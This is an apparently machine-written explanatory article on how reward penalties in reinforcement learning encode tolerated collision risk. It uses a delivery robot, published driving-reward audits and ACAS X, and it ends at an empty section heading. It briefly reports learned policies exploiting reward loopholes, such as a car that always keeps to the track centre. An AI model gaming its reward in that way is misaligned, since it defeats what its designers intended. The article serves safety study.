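# How reward and utility design captures the risk of unsafe outcomes in learned policies

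## Decision models, rewards and learned policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from feedback. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward, which is higher for results the designers prefer. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the program's rule for choosing actions, called the policy, to increase the total reward. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots, communication networks and training language models.

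The algorithm accounts for a crash or an injury only through the number the designers assign to it and how often the policy causes it. Reward design means choosing these numbers. Utility design, a related practice from decision theory, means scoring whole outcomes so that the scores rank gambles as the designers would. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, treat the choice of rewards and costs as part of a system's safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. They point out that overly protective choices can leave little benefit from using a learning system, and overly liberal ones can raise the risk significantly.

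### The delivery robot as a decision model

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a site. It earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each minute of travel. The short route takes 10 minutes but crosses a busy yard, and one trip in 1,000 ends in a collision, with no delivery. The long route goes round the yard, takes 30 minutes and never fails. The robot can also stay parked, which scores 0. For a collision, the designers subtract a penalty of size C, which they have yet to choose.

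| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | Delivery after 10 minutes | 0.999 | 90 |
| Short route | Collision, no delivery | 0.001 | −10 − C |
| Long route | Delivery after 30 minutes | 1 | 70 |
| Stay parked | Nothing happens | 1 | 0 |

The usual mathematical form for a problem like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives it five components:

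- The states are the situations that can arise. The robot's are the depot, each minute along each route, and the endings: delivered, crashed, parked.
- The actions are the choices open in each state. At the depot there are three, and on the road the robot can only carry on.
- The transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the last minute of the short route they are 0.999 for "delivered" and 0.001 for "crashed".
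- The rewards are the numbers that arrive after each step: −1 for a minute, with +100 or −C on top at the end.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

A policy in this setting is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. Bista gives the example of a robot that sees only its current camera image. Two identical images can occur at different speeds and lead to different next states, so the image alone is not a proper state. The assumption matters for safety. Suppose the yard is icy on some mornings and the robot's state leaves out the ice. Then the 1 in 1,000 figure is an average over icy and dry mornings, and no policy built on those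 states can keep the robot out of the yard only when the ice makes it dangerous.

### Return, Q-values and the Bellman equation

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later ones possibly discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor γ keeps the return finite when a task has no end and gives more weight to rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. Discounting reduces the weight of penalties in the same way, so at γ = 0.99 a penalty 100 steps ahead counts at about 37% of its size.

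When a task has a known end, γ can be 1. The robot's trips last at most 30 minutes, so what follows uses γ = 1, and every minute counts equally. In a small grid world that Murphy describes, this choice causes a problem. The only reward is 1 point at the goal, so a detour that reaches the goal can score as well as the direct route. The robot avoids this problem because it receives a penalty for each minute.

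The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, where "expected" means the average over everything that chance might do. The Q-value is one step more specific. It is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values, written Q∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, after Richard Bellman, whose work on dynamic programming dates from the 1950s:

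Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q∗(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, assuming every later choice is optimal. The equation turns a problem about whole trips into a set of conditions, each linking one step to the next. Choosing the action with the highest Q∗ value in each state gives an optimal policy.

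One can solve the equation for the robot by hand, working backwards from the endings, which have value 0 because nothing follows them. The last minute of the short route has value −1 + 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × C = 98.9 − 0.001C. Each of the nine minutes before it subtracts one more point. At the depot, the short route therefore has a Q-value of 89.9 − 0.001C, the long route 70 and parking 0.

The short and long routes have equal expected returns when 89.9 − 0.001C = 70, which gives a collision penalty of C = 19,900. The short route has the higher expected return below that penalty, and the long route does above it. The short route saves 20 minutes, worth 20 points, but losing one delivery in 1,000 lowers its average return by 0.1 points per trip. This leaves an advantage of 19.9 points per trip, which is offset by a penalty of 19,900 incurred once in 1,000 trips.

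That threshold is far above the penalty a designer might choose without doing the calculation. A penalty of 1,000, ten times the value of a delivery, lowers the short route's expected return only to 88.9, still well above the long route's 70. The optimal policy also changes abruptly at the threshold. As C rises from 19,899 to 19,901, the optimal robot goes from crossing the yard on every trip to never crossing it. A robot that took the short route on half its trips would earn the average of the two expected returns, which can never exceed the higher one. Murphy cites the general result that every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness.

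All this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. If they are, a computer can find the Q-values by value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. When γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In most applications the probabilities are unknown, so a learning algorithm works from samples instead. Q-learning, for instance, updates its estimate for an action after each step, moving it towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. When there are too many states to list the estimates in a table, a neural network approximates them. A learned policy therefore depends on estimated Q-values, and these can be wrong about the yard even when the designers have chosen C with great care.

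### Reward and utility

Designers assign rewards to individual steps and utilities to outcomes. On the short route, the robot receives ten rewards, one a minute. A utility function would instead give a single number to each of the four outcomes in the table above. Those numbers must be set so that, of any two gambles over the outcomes, the one the designers prefer has the higher expected utility.

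Murphy notes that maximising the expected sum of rewards is an instance of maximising expected utility. It makes the substantive assumption that the return itself is the utility. At C = 19,900, this assumption commits the designers to indifference between a certain 70 points and a gamble that pays 90 points 999 times in 1,000 and −19,910 otherwise. Someone could accept every figure in the table as a fair account of costs and benefits and still refuse the gamble. The return is not that person's utility, so they need either a different C or a function of the return that falls more steeply at low returns.

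Researchers disagree about whether per-step rewards can express everything people want. Under Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Murphy writes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes, and he points to work on when a utility over whole trajectories can be converted into a reward for single transitions. For example, a rule that counts the second near miss of a trip more heavily than the first cannot be converted this way unless the state includes a record of near misses.

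Bista stresses that the reward is a modelling choice. His running example is a group of drones that provide network coverage. Their reward adds up service quality and subtracts weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and broken constraints. The drones waste energy if service is weighted too heavily, and users get poor coverage if energy is. If the safety penalties are too weak, the learned policy may break the constraints while still maximising its reward.

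### Hazard, harm, severity and probability

Safety engineers had terms for describing accidents long before robots were trained with rewards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Bragg and Habli illustrate the difference between a hazard and an accident with a canister of high-pressure gas. The gas is the hazard and a violent rupture is the accident. A stronger shell or a release valve makes the accident less likely, although the gas is still there. SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers, reproduces in *System Safety* a slightly wider definition from the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, in which a hazard is a real or potential condition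 that could lead to a mishap.

For the robot, the hazard is the heavy machine moving among people, the hazardous event is a collision, and the harm is a broken ankle. The penalty C is applied to each collision, but severity measures the harm, which varies between collisions. If nine in ten collisions only dent a panel (1,000 points) and one in ten injures somebody (190,000 points), the average severity is 19,900 points, and a single C can represent only that average.

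In the ISO/IEC guide, probability also has parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The robot's 1 in 1,000 could come from people being in the yard on one trip in ten, someone stepping into the robot's path on one in ten of those trips, and the brakes acting too late in one in ten of those cases. A designer can intervene on each factor separately.

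Engineers often plot severity and probability on a grid. An earlier version of the military standard, shown in slides from NDIA, the American defence industry association, has four grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and five bands of probability. "Occasional" covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and "remote" covers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, so the robot's 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision per trip is on the border between them. But a band means little unless the unit, such as a trip or a day, is specified. At 20 trips a day, a 1 in 1,000 chance per trip means a collision every 50 days on average.

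ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Some risk always remains, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society, so engineers cannot simply measure the size of C.

### Two meanings of "risk"

The ISO/IEC guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). Multiplying the two, as is usual, gives expected harm. With C at 19,900, the short route's expected harm is 19.9 points a trip.

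In finance and much of the work on reinforcement learning, risk instead means the spread of the possible returns, or how bad the worst ones (the tail) are. A narrow passage that scrapes 19.9 points' worth of paint off the robot on every trip has the same expected harm as the yard. But the harm in the passage is the same each time, while in the yard 999 trips in 1,000 are harmless and someone is hurt on the other. Regulators are aware that multiplying likelihood by severity hides this difference. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, lists among the considerations for evaluating a risk whether it comes from a high level of hazard or from a high likelihood of harm.

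Maximising expected return accounts for expected harm but ignores how much returns vary between runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this the risk-neutral criterion and notes that it may not avoid rare, large losses. It reproduces a small example by Matthias Heger with two policies. Leaving aside a discounted term that both share, the first averages 311 but can fall as low as 44, while the second yields 310 every time. The risk-neutral criterion favours the first policy, and a worst-case criterion favours the second.

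The robot example is clearer at its threshold, where both routes average 70 points. The risk-neutral criterion therefore ranks them equally, even though the long route always returns 70 and the short route's returns have a standard deviation of about 632 and a worst value of −19,910.

A designer who dislikes that choice can raise C, or can keep C and change the objective to give bad runs more weight, for example by maximising the average return over the worst 1% of trips (a measure called CVaR). Either change can send the robot round the yard, but the two can lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose C is 25,000, which makes the long route best, and better sensors then cut the collision rate to 1 in 10,000. The short route's expected return rises to about 87.5, so a risk-neutral robot would cross the yard again. A worst-case rule would still exclude that route because a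 collision remains possible. It is not obvious which response is sensible, and the answer depends on what a collision does to people.

The calculation assumed answers to three questions that anyone designing a reward faces. The first is what value to give a collision, since 19,900 is only the point at which this robot's ranking flips. The second is whether a learner that isn't given the 1 in 1,000 figure can estimate the consequences of entering the yard from trips that nearly all end well. The third is whether expected return is the right thing to maximise when one trip can injure somebody.

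## How a utility expresses how much risk is acceptable

Designers can choose the penalty C by deciding what chance of a collision they would accept to make a delivery, then calculating C from that probability. This works only if their preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, 1944) sets out these conditions.

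### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the theorem for a learning agent, where each outcome is a history of what the agent observed and did. Let A, B and D stand for gambles over such histories, and let A ≽ B mean that a person finds A at least as good as B. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The person may be indifferent but cannot decline to compare.
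- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ D, then A ≽ D.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when "A with probability p, otherwise D" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise D", for every p between 0 and 1. If the designers prefer the long route to the short one, a chance that the robot breaks down before it sets out should not reverse that preference.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ D, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B and the gamble "A with probability p, otherwise D".

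Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. A ≽ B holds exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

u(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome, doesn't change any choice. The size of a penalty, such as 1,000, is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward for a delivery. Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change choices, because longer routes receive it more times. An extra point per minute would cancel the robot's penalty for travel time, and both routes would then have a total reward of 100 for a delivery. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to per-step rewards by adding a fifth axiom about time, and in that version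 only multiplying by a positive number still leaves every choice unchanged.

Independence has historically been the most doubted axiom, and some risk-averse choices violate it. Completeness is also demanding because it requires people to have settled preferences, and many have no settled view on whether saving 20 minutes is worth a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone.

### Turning a penalty into a tolerance

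Continuity is the axiom that links C to a level of risk. Take a delivery by the short route (90 points), staying parked (0) and a collision (−10 − C). If q is the probability of a collision, driving and parking tie when

90(1 − q) − (10 + C)q = 0, which gives q = 90 / (100 + C).

The robot is indifferent at this value of q, drives at lower values, and stays parked at higher ones. If the alternative is instead the long route, which yields 70, the same calculation gives q = 20 / (100 + C).

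| Penalty C | Highest collision risk accepted rather than staying parked | Highest collision risk accepted rather than taking the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 9,900 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 19,900 | 0.45% | 0.1% |
| 8,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 450,000 |

With a penalty of 9,900, which is 99 times the payment for a delivery, a robot that makes 20 trips a day would still make deliveries rather than stay parked, even if it had a collision every five or six days. Rearranging the formula gives C = 90/q − 100, so designers who would refuse any risk above 1 in 100,000 need a C of about 9 million.

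The table also shows that, for a fixed C, the robot's risk tolerance depends on the alternative. The robot accepts 4.5 times as much risk when the alternative is not delivering at all as when it is a slower delivery. That seems reasonable, but it means that anyone stating a tolerance has to say what the alternative is. The tolerance also changes with the other rewards. If a manager raises the delivery reward from 100 to 1,000 and leaves C at 9,900, the risk the robot accepts rather than park rises from 0.9% to 9.1%.

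### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the top robotics and machine learning venues. They examined 10 closely, mostly by writing to the authors. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. Nine gave enough information to calculate the return of a given drive.

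Knox and colleagues' simplest test compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They presume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions score the car that crashes higher.

A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose the delivery robot earned 10 points for each minute of progress, instead of 100 at the end, and lost 40 for a collision. If it crashed after five minutes, it would score 50 − 5 − 40 = 5, more than it would score by staying parked.

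For the two remaining papers they calculated the indifference point and converted it into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

Here p is the probability of a successful trip at the indifference point, so p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash. The 0.5 accounts for the crashed trip, which covers half the route. If the delivery robot's short route is 1 km long and C is 9,900, p is 0.991 and there are about 110 successful trips per collision. The robot's collisions happen at the end of the route, so the crashed trip adds the full 1 km rather than half, for a total of about 111 km per collision.

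"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares the crash rates that nine reward functions tolerate with police-reported crash rates among American drivers. Society lets sober 16- and 17-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, so the crash rate it tolerates should lie very roughly between those of sober and drunk drivers of that age. The paper estimates the drunk rate by multiplying the sober rate by 37, a published estimate of the increase in crash risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine reward functions.

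The comparison is crude. Police reports leave out many small bumps that a simulator would count as collisions, one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, and the calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for a lot of error, and the halfway-crash test doesn't depend on crash statistics.

The two tests are among eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

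| Check | What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving rather than for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference points | The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | The learned policy does something undesirable that the reward encourages | No blatant case; one car that always kept to the centre of the track |
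| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome people care about | No count; passenger comfort is their example |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same harm twice | No count; their example is a collision penalty on top of repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers tune the reward by watching what the learner does | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits parts of the problem | 9 of 10 |

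### The objection that the car will learn not to move

A practical reason to keep penalties small is that a beginner crashes often. If the penalty for each crash is large, the algorithm may correctly estimate that driving at its current level of skill is worse than not driving. It then stops driving and never improves.

The delivery robot shows the problem when the long route is closed. If C is 9,900, a novice robot that collides on 1 trip in 20 has an expected return of 90 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −410, so it parks. If C is 100, its expected return is 80, so it keeps practising. Once it collides on only 1 trip in 1,000, its expected return is also 80 with C at 9,900.

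Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the definition of the task with a teaching method. A collision is just as bad whether the car currently drives well or poorly. Designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or they can begin training with a small collision weight and raise it step by step to its true value, so that the final policy is optimized for the true weight.

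This seems right in principle, and the robot's figures show that a fixed small penalty is a poor compromise, because it still makes the novice's crash rate acceptable after the novice has improved. It is less clear whether the remedy works in practice. Knox and colleagues leave to future work an experiment showing that a car can learn from a reward that passes their checks.

### Driving rewards since the audit

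Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on rewards from 2024 to 2026. The closest work is *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, in which Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort driving rewards by type but don't calculate their risk tolerance. They found that many papers still use one flat penalty for any collision. They write that this number is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other rewards. Existing road-vehicle safety standards, including ISO 26262, don't define safety in a form that a reward designer could use.

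Some papers report enough figures for a rough estimate of how much risk their rewards make acceptable. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) is 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If we count only these rewards and give a parked car 0, driving and parking have the same expected reward when the chance of hitting a vehicle is 71%, or when the chance of hitting a pedestrian is 62.5%. Methods of this kind often limit harm through a separate cost as well, so the reward may not be the only restraint on the car.

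In *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the basic reward subtracts 200 for a collision. At every step, it also adds the car's speed in metres per second and subtracts 0.1 to discourage standing still. At the target speed of 8 metres per second on a straight road, 26 steps add more reward than a collision subtracts. The full reward subtracts another 200 at each step when a collision is imminent. With five such steps before the crash, the car would need about 150 steps at the target speed to offset the penalties.

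In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and subtract c(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. They draw the weight c at random between 0 and 1. Even at the highest weight, the reward for eight waypoints offsets the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second. This leniency is partly deliberate, because the random weights are meant to produce different kinds of drivers in the simulator.

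Penalties for idling can also make a collision the less penalized outcome. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a base collision penalty of 5 and a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling, so two idling penalties add up to more than the base penalty for one collision.

The collision penalty alone can also understate the total loss from a collision. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision sets the return for a 3.2-second stretch of driving to −5. The car also loses everything it would have earned in that stretch, and the algorithm counts no value from anything after that.

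These papers suggest that the old pattern hasn't disappeared, but they are not a representative sample, and simplified calculations can't replace Knox and colleagues' correspondence.

### Where the number can come from

#### Severity, speed and damage

Abouelazm and colleagues describe several alternatives to a flat penalty. Some designers set different penalties for hitting pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. Others calculate the damage, which is possible in a simulator but extremely hard on a real road.

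Speed at impact is easier to measure. One formula in the review multiplies a base penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is that speed. With v in metres per second, a crash at 10 m/s gets about 22 times the penalty of a crash at 2 m/s. Sisask et al. use a formula that is linear in speed, which makes the penalty only 1.7 times as large. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, which supports the steeper formula if energy is a fair guide to injury.

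Grading collisions by severity determines only how bad they are relative to one another. The designers still need a base penalty to set how many deliveries offset a collision.

#### Money

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in a currency, so that designers can add up fuel, delay, repairs and injuries without inventing weights. Governments already do something similar when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation, for example, uses standard values for statistical lives and travel time in its economic analyses (*Economic Values Used in Analyses*), and these are the two things the delivery robot has to trade off.

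The value of a statistical life is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives this as the current US figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also sets a policy for assigning comparable values to injuries.

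To apply the figure to the robot, suppose a delivery is worth $10, so a point is worth 10 cents and the penalty for a death is 142 million points. If 1 collision in 1,000 is fatal, deaths alone add 142,000 to the average penalty. The short route's expected return is then 89.9 − 142 = −52.1, so the robot takes the long route around the yard. If 1 collision in 10,000 is fatal, deaths add 14,200. The short route's expected return is then 75.7 before counting injuries, which is higher than the long route's 70.

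Even with the official figure, the robot's choice depends on how often its collisions kill people, which nobody can measure for a new machine with few collisions. The value of a life also changes with prices and incomes. The American figure was $9.1 million for 2012, so a penalty based on it would be more than a third too low today. The calculation also doesn't account for the fact that the company gains the 20 minutes while the people in the yard bear the risk of being hit.

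#### Tuning against measured behaviour

ACAS X warns airline pilots of an impending collision. Its developers model an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP and compute the advice with the lowest expected cost in each of about 15 million states. The main harm is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) assigns a cost of 1 to a near mid-air collision, 0.0025 to an alert, and 0.008 to reversing an earlier instruction, say from "climb" to "descend". The ratios between these costs are also indifference points. If an alert were certain to prevent the near collision and had no other cost, it would be worth issuing once the probability of a near collision passed 1 in 400.

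The 1 in 400 figure came from costs that the developers chose through repeated tuning, not from a survey of pilots or a value of life. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning in fifteen months. In each round, the developers simulated millions of encounters based on radar data, along with more than 100,000 real encounters in which the existing system, TCAS, had operated. They measured safety, disruption to air traffic and how acceptable the alerts would be to pilots, and ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

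The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more orders to climb or descend, which disrupt traffic most. The developers raised the penalty for alerts and added a penalty for advice that differed sharply from what the aircraft was already doing. The ninth version gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. It reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision to 1.48% of the probability with no system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS.

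The developers tuned the costs by trial and error, which Knox and colleagues treat as a warning sign. Unlike in the practice they criticise, though, the developers had an existing system to beat and fixed measures of success that did not depend on the costs. Those measures determined what counted as acceptable. The developers chose the cost of 0.0025 to meet them, so it would be a mistake to reuse it in another system as a measure of how much risk pilots will accept.

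### Infinite and lexicographic disutility

With C at 9,900, about 110 deliveries make up for one collision. Many people would object to all of these methods because they think no number of deliveries makes up for an injured person. The obvious way to express this view is to make C infinite.

An infinite penalty for collisions breaks the continuity axiom because no collision probability makes driving and parking equally good. Driving is better than parking if the probability is zero and worse if it is any higher. More seriously, every nonzero collision risk gives the same expected return. The short route's expected return is minus infinity whether the collision rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. If another vehicle might hit the parked robot, parking also has an expected return of minus infinity, and the robot has no basis for choosing any action.

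A lexicographic rule avoids this. The robot compares the probability of harm first and considers time and deliveries only to break ties, so it prefers a 1 in a billion chance of harm to a 1 in 1,000 chance. The rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, so no single utility function can represent it in general.

Its weakness is that even a tiny difference in the probability of harm overrides every benefit. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes with a collision risk of 1 in 10 million, and another takes 10 hours with a risk of 0.999 in 10 million. Under this rule, the robot takes the 10-hour route, or never leaves the depot if staying parked is safer still.

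Estimation makes this worse, because distinguishing a risk of 1.0 in a million from 1.1 in a million with reasonable confidence would take roughly 800 million trips on each route. With any realistic amount of data, chance differences between the estimates would determine which route the robot takes.

How people behave also weakens the objection about parcels and injuries somewhat. As Knox and colleagues point out, drivers sometimes refuse to set out when a collision is fairly likely, as in severe weather, but on other days the same drivers accept a small risk of killing someone for a modest convenience. A person can consistently refuse to accept a guaranteed injury for any number of parcels and still accept a tiny risk of injury, but not while maximising expected utility, which applies the same exchange rate to both trades. The main disagreement between supporters and opponents of a finite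 penalty is over whether the exchange rate should be the same.

A narrower version of the idea is to check that reward gained during a run can't make up for a collision in the same run. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how to do this before training. The method keeps separate running totals for safety, comfort and progress, and a collision divides the safety total by a large number such as 100. Verification software then tests whether anything can compensate for the lost safety reward. When a test fails, the designers get a counterexample showing where the reward goes wrong.

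ACAS X assigns infinite costs to some advice but a finite cost to near collisions. Asmar and Kochenderfer put infinite costs on, for example, any alert close to the ground, any alert in the first three seconds of tracking another aircraft, and advice that conflicts with what the other aircraft has priority to do. An infinite cost on an action bans it, which causes no difficulty as long as another action remains. But no action can rule out a near collision, so its cost must be finite for the computer to compare one risk with another.

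### What designers have to justify

A safety case has to explain why the chosen trade-off is acceptable and to whom. Bragg and Habli build theirs around the claim that the system is "acceptably safe". They require designers to identify the users and other people affected, find out what those people value, and share risks, costs and benefits fairly among them. They also ask when people should be consulted about a new trade-off if the system changes its behaviour after deployment. For the delivery robot, the people who walk through the yard would need a say in setting C.

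*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a procedure that adapts earlier guidance for machine learning in general to reinforcement learning. Developers write the safety requirements before they design the reward, and they record the reward function and any separate cost function in a development log. A verification team that did not build the system then checks the policy against the requirements, using tests the developers haven't seen.

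Imrie and colleagues give the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal at least 60% of the time, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. The reward function rewards progress towards the goal, subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and subtracts 10 for a collision, so a collision carries the same penalty as 100 unsafe steps. The 10% limit does not follow from those penalties, and they check it by counting collisions.

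The vehicle passed in 500 random trials, arriving in 60.8% of them and colliding in 5.4%. The verification team then ran another 250 trials that started it close to the obstacle. Arrivals fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. The team advises revising the training and test plans. This failure would not have been visible in the total reward, because a policy can earn a good average reward while doing badly in the situations that matter most for safety.

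A reviewer can see the penalty in a logged reward but cannot tell from it whether the number is defensible. An indifference point would help, because people can argue about whether to accept one collision in 100,000 trips rather than not deliver more easily than they can argue about a penalty of 9 million. Official guidance does not yet go into this detail. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Evaluating risks and benefits of RAS operation*, a University of York guide to robotic and autonomous systems, tells developers to justify their trade-offs between risk and benefit and account for the uncertainty in both, but its "Practical guidance" entry reads "To be determined".

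## How large a penalty must be

When designers decide how much risk to accept, they set a penalty that trades collisions against deliveries. Sometimes they want a stricter guarantee that the robot will never cause avoidable harm, however large the reward for a delivery. In some systems, a finite penalty achieves this. How large it must be depends on the range of the ordinary rewards, how long harm takes to occur, and how much chance affects the result of each action.

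### A bound for deterministic systems

The simplest case is a deterministic system, in which every action has only one possible result. Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards a wall, makes a decision ten times a second, and needs four seconds to stop from full speed. Once the wall is closer than the robot's stopping distance, a crash is certain, even though it hasn't happened yet.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such a state irrecoverable. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation, such as touching the wall, or to an irrecoverable state. The engineers list only the violations and don't have to know which states are irrecoverable, but they must assume that a violation follows any unsafe action within a fixed number of steps, H. For the robot, H is about 40, because a robot that brakes too late hits the wall within the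 four seconds.

Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that after a violation the agent receives −C at every step for ever. Thomas and colleagues then compare the best that an unsafe action can bring with the worst that a safe one can:

- The unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on. Its discounted total is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).
- The safe action leaves at least one way of staying safe for ever. Even if every step on that path pays the minimum, its total is r_min / (1 − γ).

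The unsafe action is worse whenever the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With a C of this size, every safe action has a higher Q-value than every unsafe action in the same state. An optimal policy that starts in a safe state therefore never leaves the safe states.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives these figures:

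| Steps from unsafe action to violation (H) | Penalty per step, for ever | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 646 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The last column is C / (1 − γ), the discounted sum of all the later penalties. Many programs end the run at a violation and subtract one number, which should be this sum. Subtracting the table's 0.11 once would make the penalty 100 times too small. Ten steps at the maximum reward are worth about 9.6, and a single penalty of 0.11 afterward hardly changes that.

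#### Why delay is so expensive

The factor γ^H accounts for the growth down the table. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away counts for 0.66% of its size when the agent chooses its action. The rewards it can collect on the way come sooner, so they are discounted less and count for about 20% of their size on average. Designers have to divide the penalty by 0.0066 to offset its discount, so the penalty they need grows exponentially with the delay.

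H counts steps, not seconds, so a software change that makes the robot decide more often can make a previously sufficient penalty too small. At ten decisions a second, the robot heading for the wall has an H of 40 and needs a C of about 0.49. At 100 decisions a second, the same four seconds are 400 steps. If γ stays at 0.99, C has to exceed 54.7. Raising γ to about 0.999, which keeps the discount per second the same, brings the required C back to about 0.49.

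The bound also depends on where zero lies in the reward range. The C needed for a delay of 10 steps is 0.11 if rewards run from 0 to 1, and 1.11 if they run from −1 to 0. In both cases the reward after a violation has to be about 0.11 lower than the worst ordinary reward. When ordinary rewards are negative, a crash that ends the run spares the agent further losses, and the penalty has to outweigh that benefit. With positive rewards, the agent loses future reward by crashing, which already works as a penalty. For this reason Thomas and colleagues removed the "alive bonus", a constant reward for not having fallen over, from the walking tasks on which they tested their algorithm.

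#### Using the bound in training

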